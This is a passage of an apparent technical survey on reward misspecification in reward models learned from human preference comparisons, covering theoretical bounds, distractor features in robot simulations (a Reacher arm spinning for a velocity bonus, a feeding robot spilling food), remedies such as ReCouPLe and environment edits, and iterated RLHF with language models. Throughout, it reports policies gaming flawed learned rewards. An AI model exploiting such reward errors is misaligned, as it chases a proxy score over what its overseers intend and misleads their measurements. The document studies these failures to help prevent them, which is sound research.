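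The tilt leads to a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions. Gans splits the learned reward into true quality and a spurious feature. The tilt reweights each level of quality by its contribution to the score and by how much of the spurious feature outputs at that level tend to have. If the feature is independent of quality, the second factor is the same at every level and cancels, so average quality still improves unless the errors are heavy-tailed. If bad outputs have more of the feature, strong optimisation can reverse the gain. Selection is so harmful in the model with rare overrated outputs because all the error is on bad outputs.

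*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a linear model to study extrapolation in isolation. The true reward depends only on certain directions in feature space. The learned reward is correct in those directions and wrong only in the others, which represent whatever is outside the training distribution. Gao and colleagues give a more familiar example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, even though extra length stops improving the answer beyond some point. The spoon in the feeding task is a similar case.

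In practice, the border between selection and extrapolation depends on the size of the dataset. A behaviour with probability 0.01 in each run has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 labelled runs. With probability 0.0001, it has a 97% chance of being absent from the 324 runs in Tien and colleagues' largest dataset. The starting policy can still produce the missing behaviour, so the density ratio is finite, but the reward model can only score it by extrapolating from other runs.

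An overrated behaviour is harmful only if the search reaches it. Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those a particular search will find. A language model gives almost every possible answer some positive probability, but it might need billions of attempts to produce a given one. Best-of-n sampling can only return an answer that the starting policy has produced. If 1% of outputs are bad, the highest-scoring of 69 answers is bad half of the time, but if one in a million is bad, reaching the same rate takes about 690,000 answers.

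Reinforcement learning can get much further, provided the learned reward rises along the way. In Reacher, each small increase in angular velocity raised the learned reward slightly, so the policy probably didn't have to find full-speed spinning by chance. An isolated error, with no gradual rise in reward leading to it, would be much harder to find. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, training missed a good policy whose learned reward was four times as high as that of the policy it found.

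### When the error does little harm

Even a large error in a reward model is harmless if it concerns behaviour that no policy will produce. If the model overrates speeds that a robot's motors can't reach, the density ratio at those speeds is zero and the error has no effect. This protection comes from the limits of the robot and the training algorithm, so faster motors or a better search can remove it even if the reward model stays the same.

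Underestimating bad behaviour is also harmless. Suppose the reward model in the earlier example gave the bad outputs −2.5 instead of 0.5. The error would have the same size but the opposite sign, so the mean squared error would still be 0.0225. Training would make the bad outputs rarer, as it should. The regret would be almost zero, and the bound in Theorem 1 would fall from 6.7 to 0.11. Underestimating good behaviour is more harmful, because the policy then avoids something valuable, and the mistake is hard to notice because it produces no strange behaviour.

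Weak optimisation limits the damage wherever the error lies. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that a bounded learned reward limits how much more likely training can make any output. If the rewards differ by at most w, no output can become more than exp(βw) times as likely as before. With w = 0.5 and β = 2, the limit is 2.7. Wahi gives a related bound in terms of KL divergence. If the errors lie in an interval of width M, training can change their average by at most M × √(KL/2). In the example with rare bad outputs, this limit is 0.10 at β = 2, and the actual increase is 0.025.

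A policy with a small KL divergence from its starting point can still have a larger error than one that has moved further. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the reward model overrates. One policy avoids the overrated output and has a KL divergence of 0.280. Another moves towards it and has a larger error, even though its KL divergence is only 0.013. Within the limit set by the KL divergence, the size of the error depends on the direction in which the policy moves.

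*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but a very capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. Similarly, in the example with Wahi's five outputs, the average true reward more than doubles and then falls as optimisation increases.

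The right amount of optimisation depends on how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a setting in which each answer's true reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger budget risks optimising for the reward model's errors, while a smaller one leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused.

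They tested the formula on language models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward followed √log M closely for both best-of-n sampling and the exponential tilt, although plain log M fitted almost as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%. The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers that do not appear in them. A real reward model generalises to such answers, so it can do better than the theory predicts, or much worse if it generalises wrongly.

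Good coverage differs from all of these because it exposes the error. If bad outputs made up half of the labelled data in the example, the same faulty reward model would misorder half of all random pairs, and its mean squared error would be 1.125 instead of 0.0225, so it would no longer look accurate. Training on such data would also give the model many chances to learn the correct score for bad outputs, though it might still get them wrong.

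### The theory of reward shift

The coverage theorem assumes that training is an exact tilt. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, avoid this assumption and ask the narrower question of how far a given policy's measured score can be from its true score, however the policy was trained. They use the term "reward shift" for the mismatch between the outputs the reward model was trained on and those the current policy produces.

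Their central result is that the average error under the policy is at most

√(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error on the training distribution).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of the squared density ratio over the training distribution, minus 1. The bound no longer includes the largest density ratio, so a single extreme output matters less if it is rare enough. In the example with rare bad outputs at β = 10, the first factor is 6.0 and the second is 0.15, so the bound is 0.902, and the actual average error is 0.900. The bound is far tighter here than the one in Theorem 1, but it covers only how much the learned reward overstates the policy's true reward and doesn't compare that policy with the best one available.

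Tang and colleagues also split the first factor in two. One part measures how far the prompts in use differ from those in the labelled data, and the other measures how far the policy's answers to a given prompt have moved. The first factor is at most the product of these two parts. For a robot, the equivalent of a new prompt would be a new kitchen or a new object, which can cause reward shift even if the policy has not changed.

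The full bound adds two more sources of error, one of which is sampling error, which comes from testing the policy on a finite number of prompts and answers. A larger test reduces sampling error but not the error due to reward shift, because scoring more answers with a faulty reward model only measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

The other source, which more test data also can't correct, is a shortcut in how engineers compute the KL penalty. They estimate it from samples and often clip extreme values to keep training stable. In the example at β = 10, the bad outputs have become 60 times as likely, a log ratio of 4.1. If the program clips log ratios at 2, it applies less than half of the correct penalty to those outputs.

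These results rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The training distribution must give some probability to everything the policy does, and χ² must be finite. The bound also requires the reward model's mean squared error against the true reward, which normally can't be calculated from pairwise labels. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting some of the preference data close to the current policy's behaviour, because more labels from the old distribution can reduce the training error but not the mismatch. They don't derive a rule for how to divide labels between the two distributions.

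## What the reward model is allowed to see

Some of a reward model's error comes from the measurements that engineers choose as its inputs, before anyone compares two runs. Tien and colleagues varied these inputs in their robot tasks. They call an input a causal feature if the true reward depends on it, and a distractor feature if it does not. They list 8 of the 13 inputs in Reacher as distractors, 21 of the 40 in feeding, and 23 of the 42 in itch scratching.

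In Reacher, the causal features are the offset between fingertip and target and the two torques. The distractors are the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the two angular velocities. Some distractors still carry relevant information, because the joint angles determine where the fingertip is and, together with the target's coordinates, determine the offset. The joint angles and target coordinates count as distractors because the formula for the true reward uses the offset directly.

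### Two features that move together

Chen and colleagues describe the problem in its simplest form. The true reward depends on one feature, z₁, but a second feature, z₂, closely follows z₁ in the training data. A linear reward shows what the comparisons leave open. Let z₁ and z₂ be totals over a trajectory, let the true reward be z₁, and let the learned reward be

r̂ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂.

If z₂ equals z₁ in every labelled run, this becomes

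r̂ = (w₁ + w₂) z₁.

Every prediction now depends only on the sum of the two weights. The pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all add up to 1, so they give each labelled run the same score and have the same loss, even though (−1, 2) penalises what it should reward. All four pairs also have the same held-out accuracy if the features move together in the held-out runs.

Suppose a new policy produces a run in which the two features differ, with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 10. The run's true reward is 0, but the four pairs of weights give it scores of 0, 5, 10 and 20.

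These weights all fit the comparisons equally well, so details of the training procedure determine which ones the model learns. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, as Tien and colleagues did. Among all pairs that add up to 1, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest penalty, so training gives half of the weight to the distractor. With n distractors that all equal z₁, the causal feature gets only 1/(n + 1) of the weight. The split also depends on the features' units. If z₂ is ten times z₁ in every run, the smallest weights that fit are 1/101 and 10/101, and 99% of the score comes from the distractor.

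Real features rarely match perfectly. Let z₂ = z₁ + u, where u varies independently of z₁ with standard deviation σ. The learned reward is then (w₁ + w₂) z₁ + w₂u. Comparisons can now show how to divide the weight between z₁ and z₂, but only when the two runs differ in u, and the information from each comparison grows with the square of that difference. If σ is 0.1 instead of 1, the labeller has to compare 100 times as many pairs to determine w₂ with the same precision. The term w₂u is also small then, so a model that divides the weight wrongly still misorders few held-out pairs.

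### Why the Reacher arm spins

A distractor can do harm even if its weight is small. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.95 on z₁ and 0.05 on the distractor z₂, and a good run has z₁ = z₂ = 1, so it scores 1. A run with z₁ = 0 scores higher if z₂ exceeds 20. The danger depends on the weight multiplied by how far a policy can push the feature.

In Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward included a small bonus for angular velocity. Velocities in the labelled runs were low enough that this bonus had little effect on their ranking. The reward for bringing the fingertip to the target is limited because the distance can't fall below zero, but spinning faster keeps increasing the reward until the motors reach their limit.

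The learned reward had other errors besides the velocity bonus. The true reward penalises torque at both joints, but the learned reward penalised it at one joint and rewarded it at the other in nearly every step. It also rose with one coordinate of the offset between fingertip and target when it should have fallen. Tien and colleagues think the velocity bonus was probably the most important error, because the velocities varied so much.

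Tien, He and colleagues then removed the distractors and retrained the reward model. Their published code labels the original inputs "full" and the reduced set "pure". The policy's true performance in Reacher was much better with the pure set. When they removed only some of the distractors, performance was lower than with the pure set, almost in proportion to the number that remained.

Held-out accuracy also rose slightly without the distractors, so the labelled runs contained some evidence that these inputs were irrelevant. In the linear model, this corresponds to a small but nonzero σ. The evidence was too weak to bring the weights to zero, and an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a minor improvement.

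Removing distractors requires a list of what matters. Tien and colleagues had one because they knew the formula for the true reward. For a task that a person judges by eye, nobody has such a list, and an engineer who guesses may remove something important.

### Why removing distractors did not help in feeding

In the feeding task, the most damaging error involved a causal feature, the spoon's signed offset from the mouth. If d is the spoon's distance in metres in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, the true reward along this line contains −|d|, but the reward model learned something closer to −d. Both terms are −0.3 when the spoon is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, but when it is 30 centimetres behind, the learned term is +0.3 while the true one is still −0.3.

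The labelled runs came from a robot that approached the face from the front, so they hardly distinguished the two formulas. Tien and colleagues say this is why removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task. The offset has to stay among the inputs, because the reward model can't locate the spoon relative to the mouth without it. The failure is partly due to behaviours missing from the labeller's comparisons.

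Another possible reason is that removing the distractors also removed some useful information. Tien and colleagues class the spoon's current position as a distractor, but their formula for the true reward uses it together with the previous position, presumably to measure how fast the spoon moves. The pure set contains the previous position but not the current one, and it also lacks the position of the head, from which the reward model could have inferred the missing value.

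To measure how far training moved a policy away from the labelled runs, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish steps in 50 labelled runs from steps in 50 runs of the new policy. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence, summed over both directions. In the feeding task, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward model's inputs included the distractors and 7.0 when they didn't, so the policy moved slightly further away with fewer inputs.

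### A reward model that cannot see the food

The standard inputs of the feeding simulator don't include what happened to the food. For their main experiment, Tien and colleagues added counts of the food pieces in the mouth, on the floor and on the patient. When they left these counts out, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in only 4.0% of runs, compared with 97.3% with full information. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

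In the main experiment, a reward model with full information led to a success rate of only 60.3%, far below the 97.3% in this comparison. Tien and colleagues don't specify which setup produced the higher figure, but it probably came from a larger reward network, with three hidden layers of 256 units. The KL estimate for the fully informed reward model in this comparison, 4.732, is identical to the one they list for a network of that size. Feeding was also the only task in which larger networks kept improving the policy when the dataset was large. The gap between 4.0% and 97.3% therefore fairly measures the value of the food information only if both reward models were the same size, which seems likely but isn't certain.

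Another policy had the same restricted view of the scene but was trained on the true reward, and it succeeded in 99.0% of its runs. The simulator counted the food when calculating that reward, so the policy learned by trial and error which movements delivered the food and which spilled it, without observing the food directly. A restricted view therefore harms the reward model much more than it harms the policy.

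The mechanism differs from the one in Reacher. Let the true reward be z₁ + h, where h is hidden from the reward model, and let z₂ be a visible feature that doesn't affect the true reward. Suppose that h is 0.8z₂ on average in the labelled runs. A linear reward fitted to these runs will come close to z₁ + 0.8z₂, because z₂ helps to predict the labels. When two visible features matched perfectly, the correct weights were among those with the lowest loss. Here the correct weight on z₂ is zero, but it has a higher loss than a weight near 0.8, and more comparisons only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong weight.

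Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the feeding results fit it well. Without the food counts, the reward model put more weight on one joint angle and two motor commands, none of which affected the true reward. It also put more weight on one coordinate of the spoon's offset from the mouth, which did affect the true reward. The policy moved much further from the labelled runs, with a KL estimate of 45.7, compared with 4.7 when the food counts were included.

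A good reward does exist for the restricted view. One example is a reward that penalises any action other than the one that would be chosen by the policy that succeeded in 99.0% of its runs. This reward uses only visible inputs, and maximising it makes the robot feed the patient. But nothing in the comparisons leads the reward model to it. A labeller may prefer one run to another because of a spill that the inputs don't show, and training then fits the reward model to that preference using only what the inputs do show.

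Outside a simulator, it is hard to keep a person's labels from depending on information the reward model lacks. A person watching a robot can see soup on a shirt, feel that a movement was too close, or remember where a cup stood a minute ago. The reward model gets a fixed set of sensor readings and the person's labels, with no indication of which labels depended on information outside those readings.

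### The right information in the wrong form

The itch-scratching task shows that complete information may not be enough. The reward model received all the quantities that define a valid scratch, including the tool's previous position and the previous force. Tien and colleagues tried more data, a larger network and a set of inputs without distractors, always with error-free labels, but none of these produced a robot that could scratch.

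They then added a single input, called "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just made a valid scratch. Performance improved drastically.

The value of a movement depends on its context. Moving the tool sideways is useful while it touches the skin near the itch, but not in mid-air. A weighted sum can't express this because it gives the movement the same value everywhere. A neural network can, but training pushes it to do so only if simpler rules get many labels wrong. In the labelled runs, a good robot stayed near the itch and scratched, while a random one did neither, so closeness to the itch and a few motor commands were enough to order 92.8% of the test pairs correctly.

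Tien and colleagues suspect that the reward model favoured correlations that involved few variables and lasted the whole run. Their measurements support this, since each input's influence on the learned reward stayed almost constant instead of changing when the tool touched the skin. Labels that cover a whole run add to the problem.

The "scratched" input also kept the policy closer to the labelled runs, lowering the KL estimate from 15.6 to 8.6. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors for this task, the estimate fell from 18.7 to 8.6, and the two lower estimates match to three decimal places. The reward model without distractors therefore probably had the "scratched" input too. If so, removing distractors helped in the scratching task only once the reward model had the difficult part of the task in a usable form.

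Giving the reward model a ready-made feature is a limited remedy, because an engineer who can write a program that detects a valid scratch has already written most of the reward function. The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis, because it shows that the model fails at getting from raw measurements to a concept that people find simple.

### Grid worlds with built-in shortcuts

Tien and colleagues had to find out afterwards what their reward models had learned. In 2024, Chen and colleagues deliberately built misleading features into six grid worlds, so they knew in advance which wrong goal to look for. They called the resulting failure "reward confusion" and studied it in offline learning, where the runs are recorded before anyone labels them.

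In three of the grid worlds, the agent must carry a glass of water to a goal. Its observations include ripples on the water, which appear when the agent moves and settle when it stands still. In a run that goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water coincides with success. But an agent that maximises calm water can stop anywhere. The environment is the same in training and testing, so it is the policy that breaks the correlation, as it did in Reacher.

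One of these three worlds contains obstacles that appear at random and block the agent's path. Chen and colleagues included this world because an obstacle may force the agent to stop in the wrong place while they are collecting runs. In such a run the water is calm but the agent has not succeeded, so the reward model has a chance to learn that calm water and success are different.

The other three worlds change between training and testing. In one, the agent has to go to one of four doors, and during training the correct door is usually in the upper wall. In another, it has to fetch a key, and most of the training keys are yellow. These misleading arrangements appear in 90% of the training levels. During testing, the door can be in any wall and the key can be any colour.

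Chen and colleagues kept the same inputs but changed how the comparisons were made. Their method, IMPEC, picks the recorded run whose rank would give the most information about the reward network's weights. The labeller compares this run with others until its place in a complete ranking is clear, and IMPEC then derives a label for every pair in the ranking. In the world with a row of lava, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation from 12.8 to 2.0. In the worlds with the key and the doors, the gains were too small to be meaningful.

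Chen and colleagues report p-values of 0.1 or less for the improvements on most tasks, which is weak evidence by usual standards. The method also depends on reliable answers, because one misplaced run gives many pairs the wrong label, and the researchers tested it with little noise. Still, the results suggest that an engineer can sometimes keep a distractor among the inputs and avoid the wrong goal, provided the labelled runs include some that separate the features.

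### Colour in place of size

With camera images, an engineer can't delete a distractor from a list of inputs, because every pixel mixes relevant and irrelevant information. Hwang and colleagues tested what this does to a reward model in ManiSkill, a simulator of robot arms. Each scene contains a red cube and a blue cube of different sizes, and the robot has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. In every comparison, the robot handles the larger cube in one run and the smaller cube in the other. A program always labels the run with the larger cube as preferred.

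During training, the larger cube is always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. Colour and size therefore can't be separated within a task, just like z₁ and z₂ in the linear example. Hwang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on 500 comparisons per task, then swapped the colours. The table gives the share of comparisons these models ordered correctly, averaged over three seeds.

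| Task | Usual colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Push | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Place | 0.980 | 0.460 |
| Pull | 1.000 | 0.053 |

An accuracy of 0.167 is far worse than guessing. A reward model that judged by colour alone would reverse all its answers when the colours were swapped, so its accuracy would fall from 0.833 to 1 − 0.833, or exactly 0.167. The pulling task comes close to this pattern. In pushing and placing, the models seem to have relied on a mixture of colour and other cues. Accuracy on the original test set does not reveal these differences, since the two models with perfect scores on it scored 0.610 and 0.053 after the swap.

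The reward model is less likely to use the shortcut when it receives the colour, size and position of each cube as separate numbers. With these inputs, accuracy fell from 0.980 to 0.540 on the picking task, but only from 1.000 to 0.987 on the pushing task. A likely explanation is that colour is easy to read from pixels, while a cube's apparent size also depends on its distance from the camera. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including the number of comparisons and the length of the clips, so they don't isolate the effect of images.

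Background colour can also mislead a reward model. In the Meta-World simulator, Hwang and colleagues recorded good runs of a pushing task against a blue background and bad runs against a grey one. When they swapped the backgrounds, accuracy was 0.233. In a version of the task with a wall, where the good runs had the grey background, accuracy after the swap was 0.113. These tests change the scene, whereas the Reacher policy failed by changing its own behaviour, but the data are ambiguous in the same way. Much larger visual reward models also sometimes reward a robot for acting on the wrong object.

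### Stated reasons as directions

The remedy that Hwang and colleagues propose, called ReCouPLe, uses the labeller's stated reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

The method represents everything as vectors of the same length. A trainable network turns a trajectory into a vector φ. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the dot product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

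φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits accordingly into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ.

Here is an example of the split that training uses. Let the reason be ψ = (1, 0) and the reward weights be θ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the labeller prefers run A, with vector (2, 1), to run B, with vector (1, 3). The total reward is 2.2 for A and 2.6 for B, so the model currently ranks B above A. The part of the reward along the reason correctly favours A, with 1.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The error comes from the rest of the reward, which is 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B.

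The first part of the training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, calculated from r∥ alone. In the example, r∥ gives a probability of 0.69 that the labeller prefers A, which training increases. The second part penalises the squared difference between r⊥(A) and r⊥(B), here 1.2² = 1.44, so that features unrelated to the reason can't account for the preference. A looser version only trains the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥. The third part limits r∥'s share of the total, which stops the model from putting the entire reward in the reason's direction.

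On images with swapped colours, the strict version reached 0.707 accuracy on the picking task after training on two tasks and 0.960 after four. An ordinary reward model trained on the same tasks scored 0.167 and 0.533. In the experiment with misleading backgrounds, the looser version scored 0.793 without the wall and 0.900 with it.

The projection alone doesn't guarantee that the reason's direction represents size. The trajectory network learns what the direction represents, and within a single task it could just as well learn colour. Training on several tasks favours size, because the larger cube is red in some and blue in others while the reason stays the same. If the network used the direction to represent redness, it would fail on the tasks where the larger cube is blue. An ordinary model trained on the same tasks is freer to learn "red" for one task and "blue" for another, since each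 task has its own vector θ.

All the published tests of ReCouPLe with misleading colours rely on such opposite correlations, so they don't show whether a reason would help if the larger cube were red in every task. The language model might supply some of the missing knowledge, but the trajectory network starts with no link between the word "larger" and the size of a cube in an image.

Another assumption becomes visible if we write out the reward along the reason:

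r∥ = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ‖ψ‖².

The factor ψ·θ depends only on the fixed language model. If the reason and the task description have unrelated vectors, this factor is zero and the reason can't affect the reward. If it is negative, the reward model has to represent a preferred run as having less of the stated quality. The cube task descriptions already contain the words "larger cube", so the two vectors are likely to be similar. A reason such as "it was less noisy" might have little in common with the description of a picking task.

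In Hwang and colleagues' tests with the numerical inputs, accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours was 0.783 when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, against 0.820 when all of them did. Using sixteen wordings of the reason raised accuracy to 0.867. Leaving out the penalty on r⊥ lowered average accuracy over two tasks from 0.872 to 0.726, which suggests that most of the benefit came from blocking other explanations. Adding the reason only as an extra training signal helped little.

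Policies trained on recorded runs generally succeeded more often when ReCouPLe's reward models scored the runs than when the other learned reward models did. The gains extended to a Meta-World picking task that was absent from the reward models' training comparisons, although accuracy there was only 0.663 for the strict version and 0.547 for the ordinary model.

A program generated all the reasons in these experiments, and they were always relevant. People may give an incomplete reason, or a plausible one that isn't what influenced them. For example, a labeller who likes red cubes without realising it would still write that the cube is larger. The experiments also took place entirely in simulation.

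Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attempt a similar split for language models, without stated reasons, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They train one part of the representation to predict preferences and another part to contain nothing that predicts them.

### Editing the scene

A person can also show what matters by rearranging objects. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) starts with robots that learn when someone moves the arm by hand. If a person drags the arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. Moving the arm also can't express some preferences, such as keeping a cup away from the laptop, because it doesn't change where either object is.

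In an environment edit, the robot repeats the same motion while the person changes the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. The learning method assumes that the cost falls as the edit proceeds, so each edit works like a series of comparisons.

The linear example shows why this helps. Let z₁ be the robot's closeness to the laptop and z₂ some feature of its motion. The motion is identical before and after the edit, so z₂ cancels and the difference in score is w₁ times the change in z₁. The edit therefore gives information about w₁ alone, while ordinary comparisons, in which the two features change together, give information only about w₁ + w₂. With both kinds of feedback, the learner can determine both weights.

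Ngui and colleagues tested this by placing a cup next to the laptop and requiring the robot to avoid only the laptop. None of their models identified the relevant object when trained on corrections of the robot's path, and all assigned a high cost to the area around both objects. When the edits moved the laptop away and left the cup in place, one model learned a cost close to the correct one. Two others, which had to infer spatial relations from raw positions, assigned a high cost to too large an area. An older method that lacked detailed information about the scene did not associate the cost with the laptop.

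The successful model depended on the form of its inputs, much as the scratching robot depended on its ready-made feature. For each object, Ngui and colleagues gave the model the position of the robot's gripper relative to the object, the distance between them, and the object's type and properties. Because positions are relative, moving the laptop to the left changes the inputs in the same way as moving the gripper to the right, so the model can learn the same thing from an edit as from a correction.

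In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The older method had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same cost for open and closed cups. This is a smaller version of the feeding problem. The models with that input distinguished the two cases, and those that used raw positions were better at assigning almost no cost to a closed cup. The best form of input therefore varied between the tests, even though both involved the same laptop.

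These are early results. Ngui and colleagues made the edits themselves and plan a study with other users, who may well move several objects at once or tidy the table as they edit. The team measured how closely the learned cost matched the correct one at different positions, but did not train a policy to minimise it. Edits also leave the robot's motion unchanged, so they provide no direct information about how to score unrecorded motions, such as an arm spinning at full speed, which the labeller has to see in order to judge.

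## Which behaviours are shown to the labeller

Comparisons constrain a reward model only where the labelled runs differ. In the feeding task, hardly any run moved the spoon behind the patient's head, so the comparisons barely constrained the reward there. A reward model can have such a gap and still be highly accurate, as a small example shows.

### The spoon behind the head

Suppose a labeller judges 20 runs only by how close to the mouth the spoon ends up. Nineteen runs end 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19 centimetres in front of the mouth. The other overshoots and ends 5 centimetres behind it. With d again as the signed distance in front of the mouth, the true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d, which always gives a higher score to the run that ends further back.

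The 20 runs form 190 pairs, including one tie between the two runs that ended 5 centimetres from the mouth. The learned reward correctly orders all 171 pairs of runs that stopped in front of the mouth. It ranks the overshooting run above all the others, which is right for the 14 runs that stopped more than 5 centimetres short and wrong for the 4 that came closer. It therefore misorders 4 of the 189 untied pairs, an accuracy of 97.9%. But the learned reward is highest when the arm reaches as far behind the head as it can.

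The same learned reward would be 89% accurate if 15 runs ended 1 to 15 centimetres in front and 5 ended 1 to 5 centimetres behind. If 10 runs ended on each side, at 1 to 10 centimetres, its accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

The problem remains even without the four errors. A flexible network could learn the right score for a spoon 5 centimetres behind the mouth, with scores that rise again further back. It would then order all 189 pairs correctly, but the position it scores highest could still be behind the head, where no run ended.

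In the real feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward responded to small changes in each input. The response to the spoon's offset should have changed sign when the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant. The learned reward for the scratching task had the same fault, because along one axis the tool was mostly on one side of the itch in the labelled runs. In Reacher, labelled states with high angular velocity tended to have a slightly higher true reward, perhaps because a good arm moves quickly towards its target. From this slight correlation, the reward model learned the bonus for angular velocity that made the arm spin.

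The way the researchers made the runs probably explains much of this. Independent random movements, like those mixed into the expert's runs, mostly cancel out. If each one shifts the spoon by one unit in a random direction, 200 of them typically carry it about 14 units (the square root of 200) from its starting point, while 200 movements in the same direction carry it 200 units. The dataset therefore contained good feeding, clumsy feeding and aimless jitter, but hardly any runs in which the robot skilfully did the wrong thing, which is the behaviour that training a policy on a slightly wrong reward produces.

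Another way to get runs of varied quality is to save copies of a policy at different stages of training. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues found that this worked no better than adding random actions, and sometimes worse. A half-trained policy is still attempting the right task, so its mistakes may be as limited as those of an expert policy with random actions added.

A robot that starts with a random policy moves so aimlessly that a labeller has little to choose between, and it can't learn to move better without a reward. *SPEAR* (2026) therefore starts with a temporary reward written by a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. This reward encourages the robot arm to approach an object, line up with it and touch it. Once the robot's score on this reward stops improving, training switches to the reward learned from the labeller's comparisons. The temporary reward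 makes the early comparisons more informative, but a reward for approaching an object will mostly produce the usual ways of approaching it.

### Relearning

In the loop that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, the clips come from the policy being trained, so the data cover different behaviours as the policy improves. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used this loop on nine video games, with up to 6,800 labels per game. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

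In no game did a new agent trained with a finished reward model do significantly better than the original agent, which was trained while the reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and the learned reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed.

McKinney and colleagues call this test relearning. They used the HalfCheetah runner to study what makes it fail. In every condition, a simulated labeller made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the policy that supplied the clips trained, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round (1 million to 8 million in total). For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

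Longer training between rounds improved the policy that supplied the clips, but new policies trained on the frozen reward models got worse. Reporting only the original policy's return, as is usual, would have made longer training look like an improvement.

The clips may explain this result. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, most clips had a high true reward, while those in one from the 1-million-step setting covered the whole range more evenly. A new policy begins by flailing, so it needs a reward that distinguishes a poor attempt from a slightly better one. A reward model fitted mostly to fast running has few such comparisons because its data lacks ordinary bad behaviour. This differs from the feeding data, where skilful wrong behaviour was missing.

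McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They varied the training time and examined the resulting clips, but didn't vary the mix of clips directly. They also found that longer training did not noticeably harm the new policies in a grid world of 100 cells. They suggest that in such a small world the original policy either finds the best behaviour or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

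In a larger grid world, with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, the true reward was for staying in one of the rooms. The original policies mostly did so, which left few clips of the other room. Some reward networks scored places outside the labelled region higher than anything inside it. Several new policies trained on these networks ended up with almost no true reward, but averaging five networks prevented this.

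### Labelling the current policy's behaviour

The usual remedy is to keep collecting labels while the policy trains. If the policy finds a loophole, its clips will soon show the bad behaviour often, and labellers can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues reported that the game score sometimes dropped during online training while the learned reward rose, but these drops were temporary. They found lasting exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

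In the spoon example, one round of new labels would expose the error. Suppose the robot trained on −d produces ten runs that end 20 to 29 centimetres behind the mouth, and the labeller compares them with one another and with the 20 old runs. This adds 245 pairs, and −d gets all of them wrong, so its accuracy on the old and new pairs combined falls from 97.9% to 43%.

Tien and colleagues tried the same remedy on a real reward model. They trained a reward model and a policy on the original data, then recorded ten runs of the latest policy. Their simulated labeller compared these runs with one another and with the original ones. They added the comparisons to the dataset and continued training both networks. After 50 rounds, the test error was very low, but the policy's true return and success rate were still poor.

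They call the experiment preliminary and don't explain the result. Each correction may have moved the policy to another behaviour that the reward model overrated. The policy may also have been hard to repair, because each round continued training the old one instead of starting again. The reward model's inputs also stayed the same, so any difficulty with distractors or the form of the information remained.

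The Atari result supports the reply less than it seems to, because the frozen reward models that failed in three games came from successful online training. Labelling the current policy's behaviour had evidently closed the loopholes that policy found, but a new agent took a different route through the game and found others.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated collection more thoroughly, with language models. In each of four rounds, the latest model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the labeller. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the resulting comparisons, then optimised the language model against it. They used eight random seeds for most settings.

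Repeated data collection greatly reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the true score became negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive true score even at high divergence. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in every variant.

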